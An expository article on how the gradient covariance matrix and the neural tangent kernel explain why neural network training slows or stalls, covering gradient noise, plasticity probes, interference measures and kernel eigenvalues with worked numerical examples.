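# The gradient covariance matrix and the neural tangent kernel: what they show about why neural network training slows or stops

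## What does it mean for training to slow or stop?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these values to bring the network's outputs close to the desired ones on a set of examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text. Progress is rarely steady. Some networks barely improve at any point in training. Language models improve quickly at first and then much more slowly, and a network trained on a long series of tasks can become worse at learning new ones than it was at the start. Researchers have studied these problems with two tables of numbers. The gradient covariance matrix shows whether the training examples call for changes to the parameters in similar or opposite directions, and the neural tangent kernel shows how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another.

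### Gradient descent

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is. On a single example it might be the squared difference between the network's prediction and the correct value; on a whole data set it is the average over the examples. If θ stands for the full list of parameters and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i, the loss on n examples is

L(θ) = (ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)) / n.

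The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, each entry giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Taken together, the entries form an arrow that points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, over and over:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g, where g is the gradient of L at θₜ.

The number η is the learning rate, which scales the length of the step. Since the loss is an average, its gradient is an average too. Writing gᵢ for the per-example gradient, that is, the gradient of the loss on example i alone,

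g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n.

Each example contributes one gradient vector. The training gradient is the mean of these vectors, and the parameters move in the opposite direction.

Computing every gᵢ before every step would be far too slow on a large data set. In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a new random sample of B examples, called a minibatch. This method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Most language models are trained with a variant called Adam, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients.

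### A valley and its curvature

If a network had only two parameters, x and y, we could plot its loss as height above a map. This surface is called the loss landscape, and the term is also used for networks with billions of parameters. A useful example is the loss L = ½(100x² + y²), which forms a long, narrow valley. Its walls rise steeply to the east and west, its floor rises very gently to the north and south, and its lowest point is in the middle.

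Per-example gradients are arrows on this map. The dot product of two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so for (3, 0) and (−2, 0) it is −6. The dot product is positive when the arrows point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on their lengths. In this example the cosine is −1 because the arrows point in exactly opposite directions.

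The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per parameter. It describes how the slope changes as the parameters change. The valley's Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor of the stretch. The valley's Hessian has eigenvalue 100 in the east-west direction and 1 in the north-south direction, which are the curvatures of the walls and the floor. The largest eigenvalue, 100, is the sharpness. The largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, also 100, is the condition number, and a matrix with a large condition number is ill-conditioned.

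The rank of such a matrix is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, in this case two. Rank is a crude measure, because even a floor with a curvature of one billionth would add one to it. Effective rank is less sensitive to such tiny eigenvalues, and several formulas for it are in use. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), gives a common one. It counts how many singular values, added from largest to smallest, are needed to reach a fraction 1 − δ of their total. For a Hessian like this one, the singular values are the same as the eigenvalues. With δ at 0.01, the valley has an effective rank of one, because the larger eigenvalue is 100 out of a total of 101, which is more than 99 percent.

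### Four ways progress fails

One possibility is that every per-example gradient is tiny. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with the function tanh(x), which flattens out for large positive and negative inputs. At x = 4 its slope is about 0.0013, so a learning rate of 0.1 would move x by only about 0.0001 per step, even though the function's value is almost 1 and can fall to nearly −1. Units inside a network can fail in the same way. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative on every example, the unit is dead and passes no gradient back to its incoming weights. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that these weights stay frozen unless something else shifts the unit's inputs.

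Training can also stall when the gradients of individual examples are large but cancel out. If half the examples have a gradient of 10 in some direction and the other half have −10, the mean is zero and the parameters do not move in that direction. Any step along it that lowered the loss on one half would raise it on the other. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, named this condition zero-sum learning and proposed that it is why language model training slows down early on.

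Then there is noise. Even when the mean over all the data is a good direction, a minibatch gives only an estimate of it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out what this costs. Let Σ be the covariance, in the statistician's sense, of the per-example gradients around their mean; the covariance of the minibatch gradient is then Σ/B. If H is the Hessian, the expected loss after one step is approximately

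L − η|g|² + ½η² (gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Noise leaves the second term, the expected gain, as it was and enlarges the third, the penalty for curvature. The best learning rate therefore shrinks, and the best achievable gain falls to a fraction 1/(1 + N/B) of what the exact gradient would allow. N is the gradient noise scale, tr(HΣ)/gᵀHg. If the landscape curves equally in every direction, it simplifies to

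N = tr(Σ)/|g|²,

the total variance of the per-example gradients over the squared length of their mean. A minibatch of exactly N examples obtains half the possible gain per step.

The noise can be very large. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the simplified noise scale in 433 training runs and found values of up to about a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for GPT-type language models. By the formula, at a noise scale of a million tokens, a step on 100,000 tokens would achieve one eleventh of the possible gain. But noise averages out over successive steps, so training with a small minibatch takes many steps but few extra examples.

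The formula is also only a rough guide to the best batch size in real training. It assumes plain SGD, and the simplified version also assumes equal curvature. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured directly how far they could enlarge the batch before the loss got worse, using OLMo language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The noise scale underestimated this limit by several orders of magnitude. Aach and colleagues also found it too low for language and image generation, but too high for image classification.

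Noise and cancellation are closely related, since per-example gradients that cancel also have a large variance relative to their mean. They differ in whether using more data per step helps. A larger minibatch brings the gradient estimate closer to the true mean, which helps if that mean is large enough to be useful. But if the mean is small because the gradients oppose each other, a larger minibatch doesn't increase it.

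The remaining failure comes from the shape of the valley. In a one-dimensional bowl with curvature S, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηS. If S exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the parameter jumps from side to side, further out each time. The valley's walls have S = 100, so the learning rate must stay below 0.02. Along the floor, where S = 1, a learning rate of 1 would reach the bottom in one step. At a learning rate of 0.01, the distance along the floor shrinks by 1 percent per step and takes about 69 steps to halve. Even the best fixed learning rate, 2/101, takes about 35 steps to halve it. The condition number measures how much the steep direction slows progress along the shallow one.

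Real networks often cross the limit on sharpness. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) follows an image network trained by gradient descent on its full data set with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. The sharpness crossed the limit at around step 2,900. The parameters began to oscillate between the valley walls and the loss rose, then the sharpness dropped by itself and the oscillation died down. This cycle recurred for the rest of the run, while the loss fell over the long term. A learning rate low enough to keep the sharpness under the limit avoids the oscillation but slows training. In one comparison from *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), training took 3,700 steps at such a rate, against 1,000 at a larger one.

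### Slow descent, plateau and minimum

A flat stretch in a loss plot can mean that training has reached a minimum, is stuck on a plateau where the loss is still high, or is descending very slowly. Only the first rules out a lower loss nearby. Where the gradient is exactly zero, the eigenvalues of the Hessian help to tell the cases apart. If all of them are positive, the point is a local minimum, which is lower than its surroundings but may not be the lowest point overall. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, and the loss still falls in at least one direction. A mixture of signs is much more likely when there are very many parameters.

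The length, or norm, of the training gradient is a poor gauge of how much training remains. *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) points out that large regions of near-zero gradient may lie far from any global solution. The gradient also need not shrink as training succeeds. In the experiments in *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024), the gradient norm fell for the language model BERT and on the small image set CIFAR-10, hardly fell for GPT-2, and rose on the large image set ImageNet, even though the loss kept improving. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, saw a similar rise in a language model with 120 million parameters when it was trained on 200 billion tokens, but not when it was trained on 10 billion. A correction to the optimizer removed most of the rise, which suggests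 that the gradient norm depends partly on the training recipe and not just on how much training remains.

### Plasticity and the probe task

In many applications the task changes during training, and the question becomes whether the network can still learn. Plasticity is a network's ability to reduce its loss on a new task by further gradient training. Klein and colleagues note that the literature has no single definition, and that some researchers measure performance on unseen data instead of the training loss. Lyle and colleagues (2024) consider a network to have lost plasticity if it cannot optimize its objective as effectively as a freshly initialized network, one whose parameters are still random. Loss of plasticity may be temporary, since a network can enter an ill-conditioned region and later leave it.

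Plasticity is a network's ability to learn, while capacity is the range of functions it could represent with the right parameters. A billion-parameter network with every unit saturated could represent many functions but can learn almost none of them. Loss of plasticity also differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on an old one.

To measure plasticity, researchers give a copy of the network a test. The standard version comes from Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, who studied reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn from rewards and whose prediction targets shift as they learn. Every 5,000 steps they paused the agent's training, copied its parameters, and trained the copy for 2,000 steps on an artificial task, the probe task. They recorded the copy's final loss, repeated the test with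 ten different random target functions, and resumed the original run from the saved parameters. The target for an input x was

a + sin(10⁵ f(x; ω₀)),

where f(x; ω₀) is the output of a network of the same design with random parameters ω₀, and a is the current network's mean prediction. The factor of 100,000 makes the sine so sensitive that the targets vary almost at random from one input to the next. Doing well requires the copy to change its predictions in arbitrary directions.

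The plasticity of the parameters θₜ is then

P(θₜ) = b − (average final loss on the probe tasks),

where b is a baseline, for example the loss from always predicting the mean of the targets. Suppose that b is 0.5, that a copy of the initial network ends the probe with a loss of 0.05, and that a copy from late in training ends with 0.30. Plasticity has gone from 0.45 to 0.20, a change of −0.25. The baseline drops out of the change, so its exact value matters little.

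A high final loss on the probe can mean either that the copy got stuck or that it ran out of time. To distinguish the two, Lyle and colleagues looked at the learning curves within the probe. For an image network on CIFAR-10, copies from later in training had shallower and more erratic curves, with no sign of an early plateau at a high loss. These copies had lost plasticity in the sense that their loss fell slowly. The probe's 2,000 steps are too few to show where the loss would eventually settle, and other networks may fail differently.

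The choice of probe also matters. In the original version, the spread of the network's existing predictions contributes to the starting loss, and this spread changes during training. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) instead add the sine of a random angle to the network's current prediction on each input, which keeps the starting loss roughly constant. They define plasticity as the fraction of that loss that training removes. This makes checkpoints easier to compare, but it also changes the test somewhat, because the copy only has to perturb what it has learned rather than overwrite it.

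### What an average leaves out

A probe can show that a network learns slowly, but neither the probe nor the training gradient shows why. For instance, four training examples might each have a gradient of 0.1 in some direction, while another four have gradients of 10.1, −9.9, 10.1 and −9.9. The mean is 0.1 in both cases, so gradient descent takes the same step. That step slightly lowers the loss on every example in the first set, but in the second set it lowers the loss considerably on two examples and raises it almost as much on the other two.

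A table of the dot products between every pair of gradients distinguishes the two cases. Every entry is 0.01 for the first four examples, and close to 100 or −100 for the second four. The squared length of the mean gradient always equals the average of the entries, which is 0.01 in both tables, so that length doesn't show the difference between them. The gradient covariance matrix is a table of this kind with every gradient scaled to length one, and the neural tangent kernel is the corresponding table for the gradients of the network's output.

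These tables are also small enough to compute, because they have one row per example, whatever the size of the network. Lyle and colleagues used 512 examples. By contrast, the Hessian of a network with a billion parameters has a billion rows and a billion columns.

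## What does the gradient covariance matrix measure?

The gradient Gram matrix, G, is the table of dot products between the gradients of k training examples:

Gᵢⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ.

The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the gradients. Suppose that a network has two parameters and that three examples have the gradients (3, 0), (4, 0) and (−5, 1). Then G is:

| | (3, 0) | (4, 0) | (−5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
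| **(3, 0)** | 9 | 12 | −15 |
| **(4, 0)** | 12 | 16 | −20 |
| **(−5, 1)** | −15 | −20 | 26 |

The gradient covariance matrix, C, has the same layout but contains cosines instead of dot products. Lyle and colleagues gave this formula in their 2023 paper on plasticity:

Cᵢⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ / (|gᵢ| |gⱼ|).

The diagonal entries are all 1. In the example, the cosine is 1 between (3, 0) and (4, 0), and about −0.98 between (−5, 1) and either of them.

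Dividing by the lengths makes C easy to read but removes information about how much each example contributes to the training step. If three examples have gradients of 10, −1 and −1 along a single parameter, C shows one example opposed to two. But the mean gradient is 8/3, so the large gradient determines the direction of the step. C also can't show that training has almost stopped because the gradients are tiny, since it would stay the same if every gradient became a million times smaller.

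### One name for several matrices

The Σ in the formula for the noise scale is the parameter-space gradient covariance, which has one row and one column per parameter:

Σ = [(g₁ − g)(g₁ − g)ᵀ + … + (gₖ − g)(gₖ − g)ᵀ] / k.

Here g is the mean of the k gradients, and for any vector a, the matrix aaᵀ contains the products of all pairs of its entries. If we leave out the subtraction of g, we get the uncentred second-moment matrix,

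M = (g₁g₁ᵀ + … + gₖgₖᵀ) / k.

Papers use "gradient covariance" or a similar phrase for each of C, Σ and M. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) uses it for Σ. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, call Σ the "covariance of gradients" and write it as K, which is also the usual letter for the neural tangent kernel. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, write C for Σ divided by the minibatch size. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, write C for M and complain that other researchers often mistake M for a measure of curvature.

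| Source | Symbol | One row per | Subtracts the mean? | Scales gradients to length one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyle and colleagues | C | example | no | yes |
| Jastrzębski and colleagues | K | parameter | yes | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | C | parameter | yes | no |
| Thomas and colleagues | C | parameter | no | no |
| Thomas and colleagues | S | parameter | yes | no |

### How the small and large matrices are related

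Although M is usually far larger than G, G/k and M have the same non-zero eigenvalues. To see why, let A be the matrix whose rows are the k gradients, so that G = AAᵀ and kM = AᵀA. Suppose that v is an eigenvector of G with a non-zero eigenvalue λ:

AAᵀv = λv.

Multiplying both sides by Aᵀ gives

AᵀA(Aᵀv) = λ(Aᵀv).

So Aᵀv is an eigenvector of kM with the same eigenvalue. (Aᵀv can't be zero, because multiplying it by A gives λv, which is not zero.) The same argument works in the other direction, and dividing both matrices by k gives the result. In the example, G has eigenvalues 50.5, 0.5 and 0, and 3M, which has only two rows, has eigenvalues 50.5 and 0.5.

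*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) uses the same method on successive parameter updates to avoid computing a matrix with one row per parameter. The eigenvectors also come in pairs, where v assigns a number to each example and Aᵀv is the corresponding direction in parameter space. *Neural Spectrum Alignment* (2019) describes the same pairing for the gradients of a network's output.

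Subtracting the mean changes M into Σ = M − ggᵀ. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) calls this a rank-one update because ggᵀ has rank one. The centred gradients add up to zero, so Σ has at most k − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. Jastrzębski and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues of Σ from a small Gram matrix of centred minibatch gradients, usually 25, which gave 24 non-zero eigenvalues.

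M and Σ are equal where the mean gradient is zero, as Thomas and colleagues point out. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the mean term near a minimum. Elsewhere the difference can be large, because centring removes the mean gradient, which gradient descent follows.

### From dot products to changes in loss

Suppose that a training step uses example j alone, so that the parameters change by −ηgⱼ. If the step is small, the loss on example i changes by approximately the dot product of gᵢ with the change in the parameters:

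change in ℓᵢ ≈ gᵢ · (−ηgⱼ) = −ηGᵢⱼ.

In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) derive this relation and use it to study how learning from one example carries over to others. With a learning rate of 0.001, a step on the example with gradient (3, 0) lowers the loss on the (4, 0) example by about 0.012 and raises it on the (−5, 1) example by about 0.015. Because G is symmetric, interference between two examples is always mutual for small steps of plain gradient descent, so a step on the (−5, 1) example also raises the loss on the (3, 0) example by about 0.015.

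A normal training step uses the mean gradient. It lowers the loss on example i by about η(gᵢ · g), which is η times the average of row i of G. Averaging over all the rows gives the fall in the mean loss:

fall in mean loss ≈ η|g|² = η × (sum of all entries of G) / k².

In the example, the entries sum to 5, so the mean loss falls by 5η/9. The row averages are 2, 2.67 and −3, so the step lowers the loss on the (3, 0) and (4, 0) examples by 2η and 2.67η, but raises it on the (−5, 1) example by 3η.

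Both formulas leave out curvature, which matters when steps are large. They also assume plain gradient descent. Adam gives each parameter its own step size, so the dot products would have to weight each parameter by that step size.

### Why the signs matter

Changing the gradient (−5, 1) to (5, 1) makes the four negative entries of G positive and leaves the others the same. The entries then sum to 145 instead of 5, so the mean loss falls by about 16.1η, 29 times as much as before. The loss also falls on all three examples.

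Yet the eigenvalues of G have not changed. The new matrix is the old one with the signs of the off-diagonal entries in its third row and third column reversed. Reversing the sign of the third entry of any eigenvector of the old matrix gives an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of C are also unchanged, at about 2.97, 0.03 and 0. Any measure based only on these eigenvalues, such as rank, effective rank or condition number, is therefore the same for both sets of gradients.

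When C has an effective rank near one, the gradients lie along nearly the same line. Lyle and colleagues point out that this can indicate generalization if the gradients' dot products are positive, or interference if they are negative. Low rank can therefore accompany fast learning or almost none, and only the signs of the dot products distinguish the two cases. Those signs depend partly on whether the network's predictions are too high or too low.

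Eigenvectors do preserve this information. The leading eigenvector of G is about (0.42, 0.56, −0.71) for the original gradients and (0.42, 0.56, 0.71) after the replacement. In the original vector, the third entry has the opposite sign from the other two, which identifies the third example as the one whose gradient opposes the others.

The eigenvalues of Σ also differ between the two cases, because reversing a gradient moves the mean. Their sum, the total variance, is 16.4 for the original gradients and 0.89 after the replacement. The simplified noise scale, tr(Σ)/|g|², falls from 29.6 to 0.055. But Σ alone doesn't measure how closely the gradients' directions agree. Adding (100, 0) to each of the original gradients would make them all point in nearly the same direction without changing Σ.

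### How to read a heat map

Researchers often draw C as a heat map, a grid in which the colour of each square represents the cosine between two examples' gradients. If only the diagonal stands out, the gradients are nearly at right angles, and a small step on one example hardly affects the others. If the whole grid has the same positive colour, the gradients share a direction, and a step on any example helps all of them.

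*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates both patterns with a linear model trained on four examples. In the "random" data set, each example has its own input feature, so the gradients are at right angles. In the "real" data set, the examples also share one feature, which makes the cosine between any two examples' gradients 0.5. At the start of training, the average entry of G is 0.25 for the random data and 1.25 for the real data, so the mean loss falls five times as fast on the real data. The first step also lowers the loss on a held-out fifth example, but only with the real data. The model can still fit the random data, but it has to learn each example separately.

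Positive blocks along the diagonal indicate groups of examples with similar gradients. Fort and colleagues found such groups in an image network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. When they sorted the classes into broader categories, the cosines between gradients were higher within a category than between categories, although the network had trained only on the narrow classes. Where blocks away from the diagonal are negative, a step that helps one group harms the other.

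The order of the examples changes how the matrix looks as a heat map. In a random order, two groups of examples with opposing gradients look like scattered light and dark squares. Sorting by class, or by each example's entry in the leading eigenvector, can bring out the blocks without changing any eigenvalue. Lyle and colleagues say that a low-rank matrix shows blocks once the examples are in a suitable order, which is true when the gradients fall into distinct groups but not in general. For example, gradients that fan out evenly in a plane give a rank-two matrix whose heat map has smooth bands instead of blocks.

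Faint colours can also be meaningful, because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019) note in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* that the cosines between such vectors shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. If the gradients of a network with a million parameters pointed in random directions, a typical cosine would be about 0.001, so a cosine of 0.05 is far larger than chance would produce.

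Noise in individual gradients also brings the cosines between groups closer to zero. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) corrects for this when comparing 35 data sets, each with questions from one benchmark in one answer format. To compare two data sets, it takes 64 examples from each and averages the cosines over all pairs with one example from each set. It then divides this average by the square root of the product of the average cosines within each data set. If the average is 0.04 within both data sets and 0.03 between them, the corrected alignment is 0.75. Two groups can therefore have similar underlying directions even if the block comparing them looks almost blank.

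### A limit on opposition

A heat map can be entirely positive, but a large one can't be strongly negative everywhere outside the diagonal. Let uᵢ be the gradient of example i scaled to length one, and let m be the mean off-diagonal cosine. The squared length of the sum of the uᵢ equals the sum of all the entries of C, and it can't be negative:

0 ≤ |u₁ + … + uₖ|² = k + k(k − 1)m.

Rearranging gives

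m ≥ −1/(k − 1).

For two gradients the limit is −1, for three it is −0.5, and for 512 it is about −0.002.

The mean off-diagonal cosine reaches this limit whenever the scaled gradients add up to zero, which can happen in very different ways. The gradients could point from the centre to the corners of a regular simplex, the generalization of an equilateral triangle to more dimensions. *Large signed sums of unit vectors* (2026) explains that these vectors all have the same negative cosine with one another. With 512 gradients, every off-diagonal cosine would be −0.002, too close to zero to see on a heat map. Alternatively, 256 gradients could point one way and 256 the opposite way. The heat map would then contain only cosines of 1 and −1, but their off-diagonal mean would again be −0.002.

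The bound also limits how many gradients can all oppose one another. If every pair in a set has a cosine of −0.1 or lower, the set has at most 11 members. If every pair has a cosine of −0.5 or lower, it has at most three. Strong opposition among hundreds of examples must be between groups of examples with similar gradients, because gradients that strongly oppose the same gradient are similar to each other. If two gradients each have a cosine of −0.9 with a third, their cosine with each other is at least 0.62. On a sorted heat map, this opposition appears as positive blocks along the diagonal and negative blocks between the groups.

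Subtracting the mean before computing cosines can make gradients look opposed when they aren't. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if k centred vectors have equal lengths, the mean cosine between pairs is exactly −1/(k − 1), whatever the data. The paper studies other vectors inside language models, but the same algebra applies to gradients. It also withdraws evidence from an earlier report by the same researchers, who had treated this value as a sign of learned structure.

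### Single-number summaries

Before Lyle and colleagues used C to study plasticity, other researchers had already condensed the same dot products into single numbers. Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Diversity*, wanted to know how large a minibatch can be before it wastes computation when many machines train a network together. They defined gradient diversity as

Δ = (|g₁|² + … + |gₙ|²) / |g₁ + … + gₙ|²,

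which is the sum of the diagonal of G divided by the sum of all its entries. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, still uses this measure and gives some reference values. Diversity is 1/n if the gradients are identical and 1 if they are at right angles. It is above 1 exactly when the off-diagonal entries have a negative sum.

Yin and colleagues proved that steps on minibatches much smaller than nΔ make nearly as much progress per example as steps on single examples. Expanding the formula shows that nΔ is the simplified noise scale plus one. High diversity helps when spreading work over many machines, but it also means that the mean gradient is short compared with the individual gradients. For the gradients (3, 0), (4, 0) and (−5, 1), the diversity is 10.2. Replacing (−5, 1) with (5, 1) lowers it to 0.35, close to the minimum of one third.

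Fort and colleagues proposed a measure called stiffness, which is the average cosine between the gradients of two different examples. They also used a version that averages only the signs of the dot products. In their image experiments, stiffness fell towards zero once the network began to overfit, even between images of the same class. An overfitting network is still improving on its training data but not on new data, so low stiffness doesn't necessarily mean that training has stopped.

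Averaging stiffness over a large set of examples is a poor way to detect opposition, because the bound on the mean cosine keeps the average from falling much below zero. Separate averages within and between classes are more informative. When Fort and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify pairs of sentences, stiffness within classes started high and fell towards zero, while stiffness between classes started negative and rose towards zero. A single average over all pairs would have mixed the two trends.

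Sankararaman and colleagues instead measured the pair of gradients that conflict most. Their gradient confusion is the size of the most negative dot product between two different gradients, or zero if none is negative. For certain loss functions, they proved that SGD with a constant learning rate approaches the minimum quickly at first, but may then stall above it by an amount proportional to the confusion. With N training examples, the proof requires a learning rate N times smaller than the usual limit, which is far below normal practice. Their experiments measured cosines between the gradients of 128-image minibatches rather than dot products between the gradients of single examples, so the results support the general idea more than the exact bound.

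Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, compared these measures and identified a weakness in each. Diversity is most sensitive to strongly negative cosines, which are rare in high dimensions. Stiffness gives tiny gradients as much weight as large ones, and confusion depends heavily on gradient length. They proposed an alternative called alignment, which is the average off-diagonal entry of G divided by the square of the average gradient length.

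The table shows how each measure responds when (5, 1) replaces (−5, 1) in the three-gradient example.

| Measure | How to compute it | With (−5, 1) | With (5, 1) | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient diversity | Diagonal sum of G divided by the sum of all entries | 10.2 | 0.35 | Which examples conflict |
| Cosine stiffness | Mean off-diagonal entry of C | −0.32 | 0.99 | Gradient lengths and the spread of the cosines |
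| Sign stiffness | Mean sign of the off-diagonal entries | −0.33 | 1 | The size of every dot product |
| Gradient confusion | Size of the most negative off-diagonal entry of G | 20 | 0 | Every pair except the worst |
| Alignment | Mean off-diagonal entry of G divided by the squared mean length | −0.47 | 0.96 | Which examples conflict |

Diversity and alignment also take little computation. Mehta and colleagues note that the sum of the off-diagonal entries of G equals the squared length of the summed gradient minus the sum of the squared lengths of the individual gradients. This avoids comparing every pair of gradients, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of examples instead of its square. Finding which examples conflict still requires the individual entries of the matrix.

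## How does the neural tangent kernel set the speed of learning?

The signs in the gradient covariance matrix depend partly on the labels, because changing an example's label can reverse its loss gradient. The neural tangent kernel leaves out the labels because it is computed only from the gradients of the network's output. Combining it with the current errors shows how the next small step of gradient descent will change the network's outputs.

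### From parameters to outputs

Suppose that a network has a single output, and write fᵢ for its value on example i. The output gradient Jᵢ is the list of derivatives of fᵢ with respect to all the parameters. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix with these lists as its rows. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced, is the matrix

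K = JJᵀ, with entries Kᵢⱼ = Jᵢ · Jⱼ.

Researchers call the kernel the empirical NTK when they compute it on a finite network. If the network has several outputs, J has one row for each pair of example and output, so 512 images and ten classes give a kernel with 5,120 rows.

Let qᵢ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to fᵢ. For the squared loss ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is the correct value, qᵢ is simply the prediction error fᵢ − yᵢ. By the chain rule, the loss gradient of example i is

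gᵢ = qᵢJᵢ.

The formulas are shortest for the sum of the losses. (For the mean over n examples, η/n takes the place of η.) The gradient of the sum is q₁J₁ + … + qₙJₙ, or Jᵀq, so one step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

Δθ = −ηJᵀq.

For a small step, each output changes by the dot product of its output gradient with Δθ. For all the outputs together, that is

Δf ≈ JΔθ = −ηJJᵀq = −ηKq.

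The total loss changes by approximately the dot product of q with the change in the outputs:

change in loss ≈ q · Δf ≈ −ηqᵀKq.

Since qᵀKq equals |Jᵀq|², it can't be negative, and a sufficiently small step never raises the total loss. But qᵀKq can still be close to zero when the errors are large. Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, divide it by |q|² to get the progress per unit of error. This ratio lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of K. If q lies in a direction with eigenvalue zero, the step has no first-order effect on the loss. Such directions exist whenever K has more rows than the network has parameters.

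The same formulas hold on average for SGD, because the minibatch gradient equals the full-batch gradient on average. For Adam, K needs the same reweighting by step size as G.

### Fast and slow directions

Now suppose that K stays fixed and the loss is the squared loss, so that q is the vector of errors. Each step changes the errors by −ηKq, which means that

qₜ₊₁ = (I − ηK)qₜ,

where I is the identity matrix. If v is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, the part of the error along v is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every step. After t steps it has been through this multiplication t times:

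(part along v after t steps) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ × (part along v at the start).

Each part shrinks independently of the others, and parts with larger eigenvalues shrink faster as long as ηλ is below 1.

The simplest interesting case has two examples and the kernel

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Example 1** | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Example 2** | 0.9 | 1 |

The output gradient of a linear model is its input, so a linear model has this kernel if its two inputs are unit vectors about 26 degrees apart. The eigenvector (1, 1) represents an error that the two examples share and has eigenvalue 1.9, while (1, −1) represents a difference between their errors and has eigenvalue 0.1.

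With a learning rate of 0.5, one step multiplies the shared error by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, a fall of 95 percent. The same step multiplies the difference by 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the difference takes 59 steps to fall by 95 percent. If the errors start at 3 and 1, the shared error is 2 and half the difference is 1. Training then proceeds as follows.

| Step | Shared part | Half the difference | Errors | Total loss |
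|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3, 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05, −0.85 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.91, −0.90 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.60 | 0.60, −0.60 | 0.36 |
| 59 | 0.000 | 0.05 | 0.05, −0.05 | 0.002 |

The first step removes 82 percent of the loss, and the second removes only 11 percent of what is left. The slowdown comes entirely from the high off-diagonal entry, since no unit has died and the gradients contain no noise. When the errors are 1 and −1, the first example's gradient lowers its own output by 0.5, but the second example's gradient raises that same output by 0.45, so the output falls by only 0.05.

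A larger learning rate helps only up to a limit. As in the valley with steep walls, that limit is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, or about 1.05 in this example. The best fixed learning rate is 1, which multiplies the shared error by −0.9 and the difference by 0.9 at each step. Even at this rate, it takes 29 steps to reduce both by 95 percent.

The condition number, κ, again measures the slowdown. If η is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, each step removes 1/κ of the part of the error that shrinks most slowly, which is 1/19 in this case. Multiplying the kernel by ten wouldn't help, because the largest safe learning rate would become ten times smaller. For this reason, Rosseau and colleagues measure the ability to learn an unknown task by the kernel's condition number instead of its size.

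### Where the errors lie

A large condition number does not slow learning if the errors lie in the fast directions. With the kernel above, errors of 1 and 1 vanish almost at once, while errors of 1 and −1 fade slowly. So the same network can learn one set of labels quickly and another slowly.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) used this to explain why networks take longer to fit random labels than correct ones. The researchers computed the kernel for a very wide network with one hidden layer, using images from two classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The correct labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, whereas random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. The network learned the random labels more slowly, as the formula predicts. Training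 was slower still on labels constructed to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The researchers found the same pattern on CIFAR.

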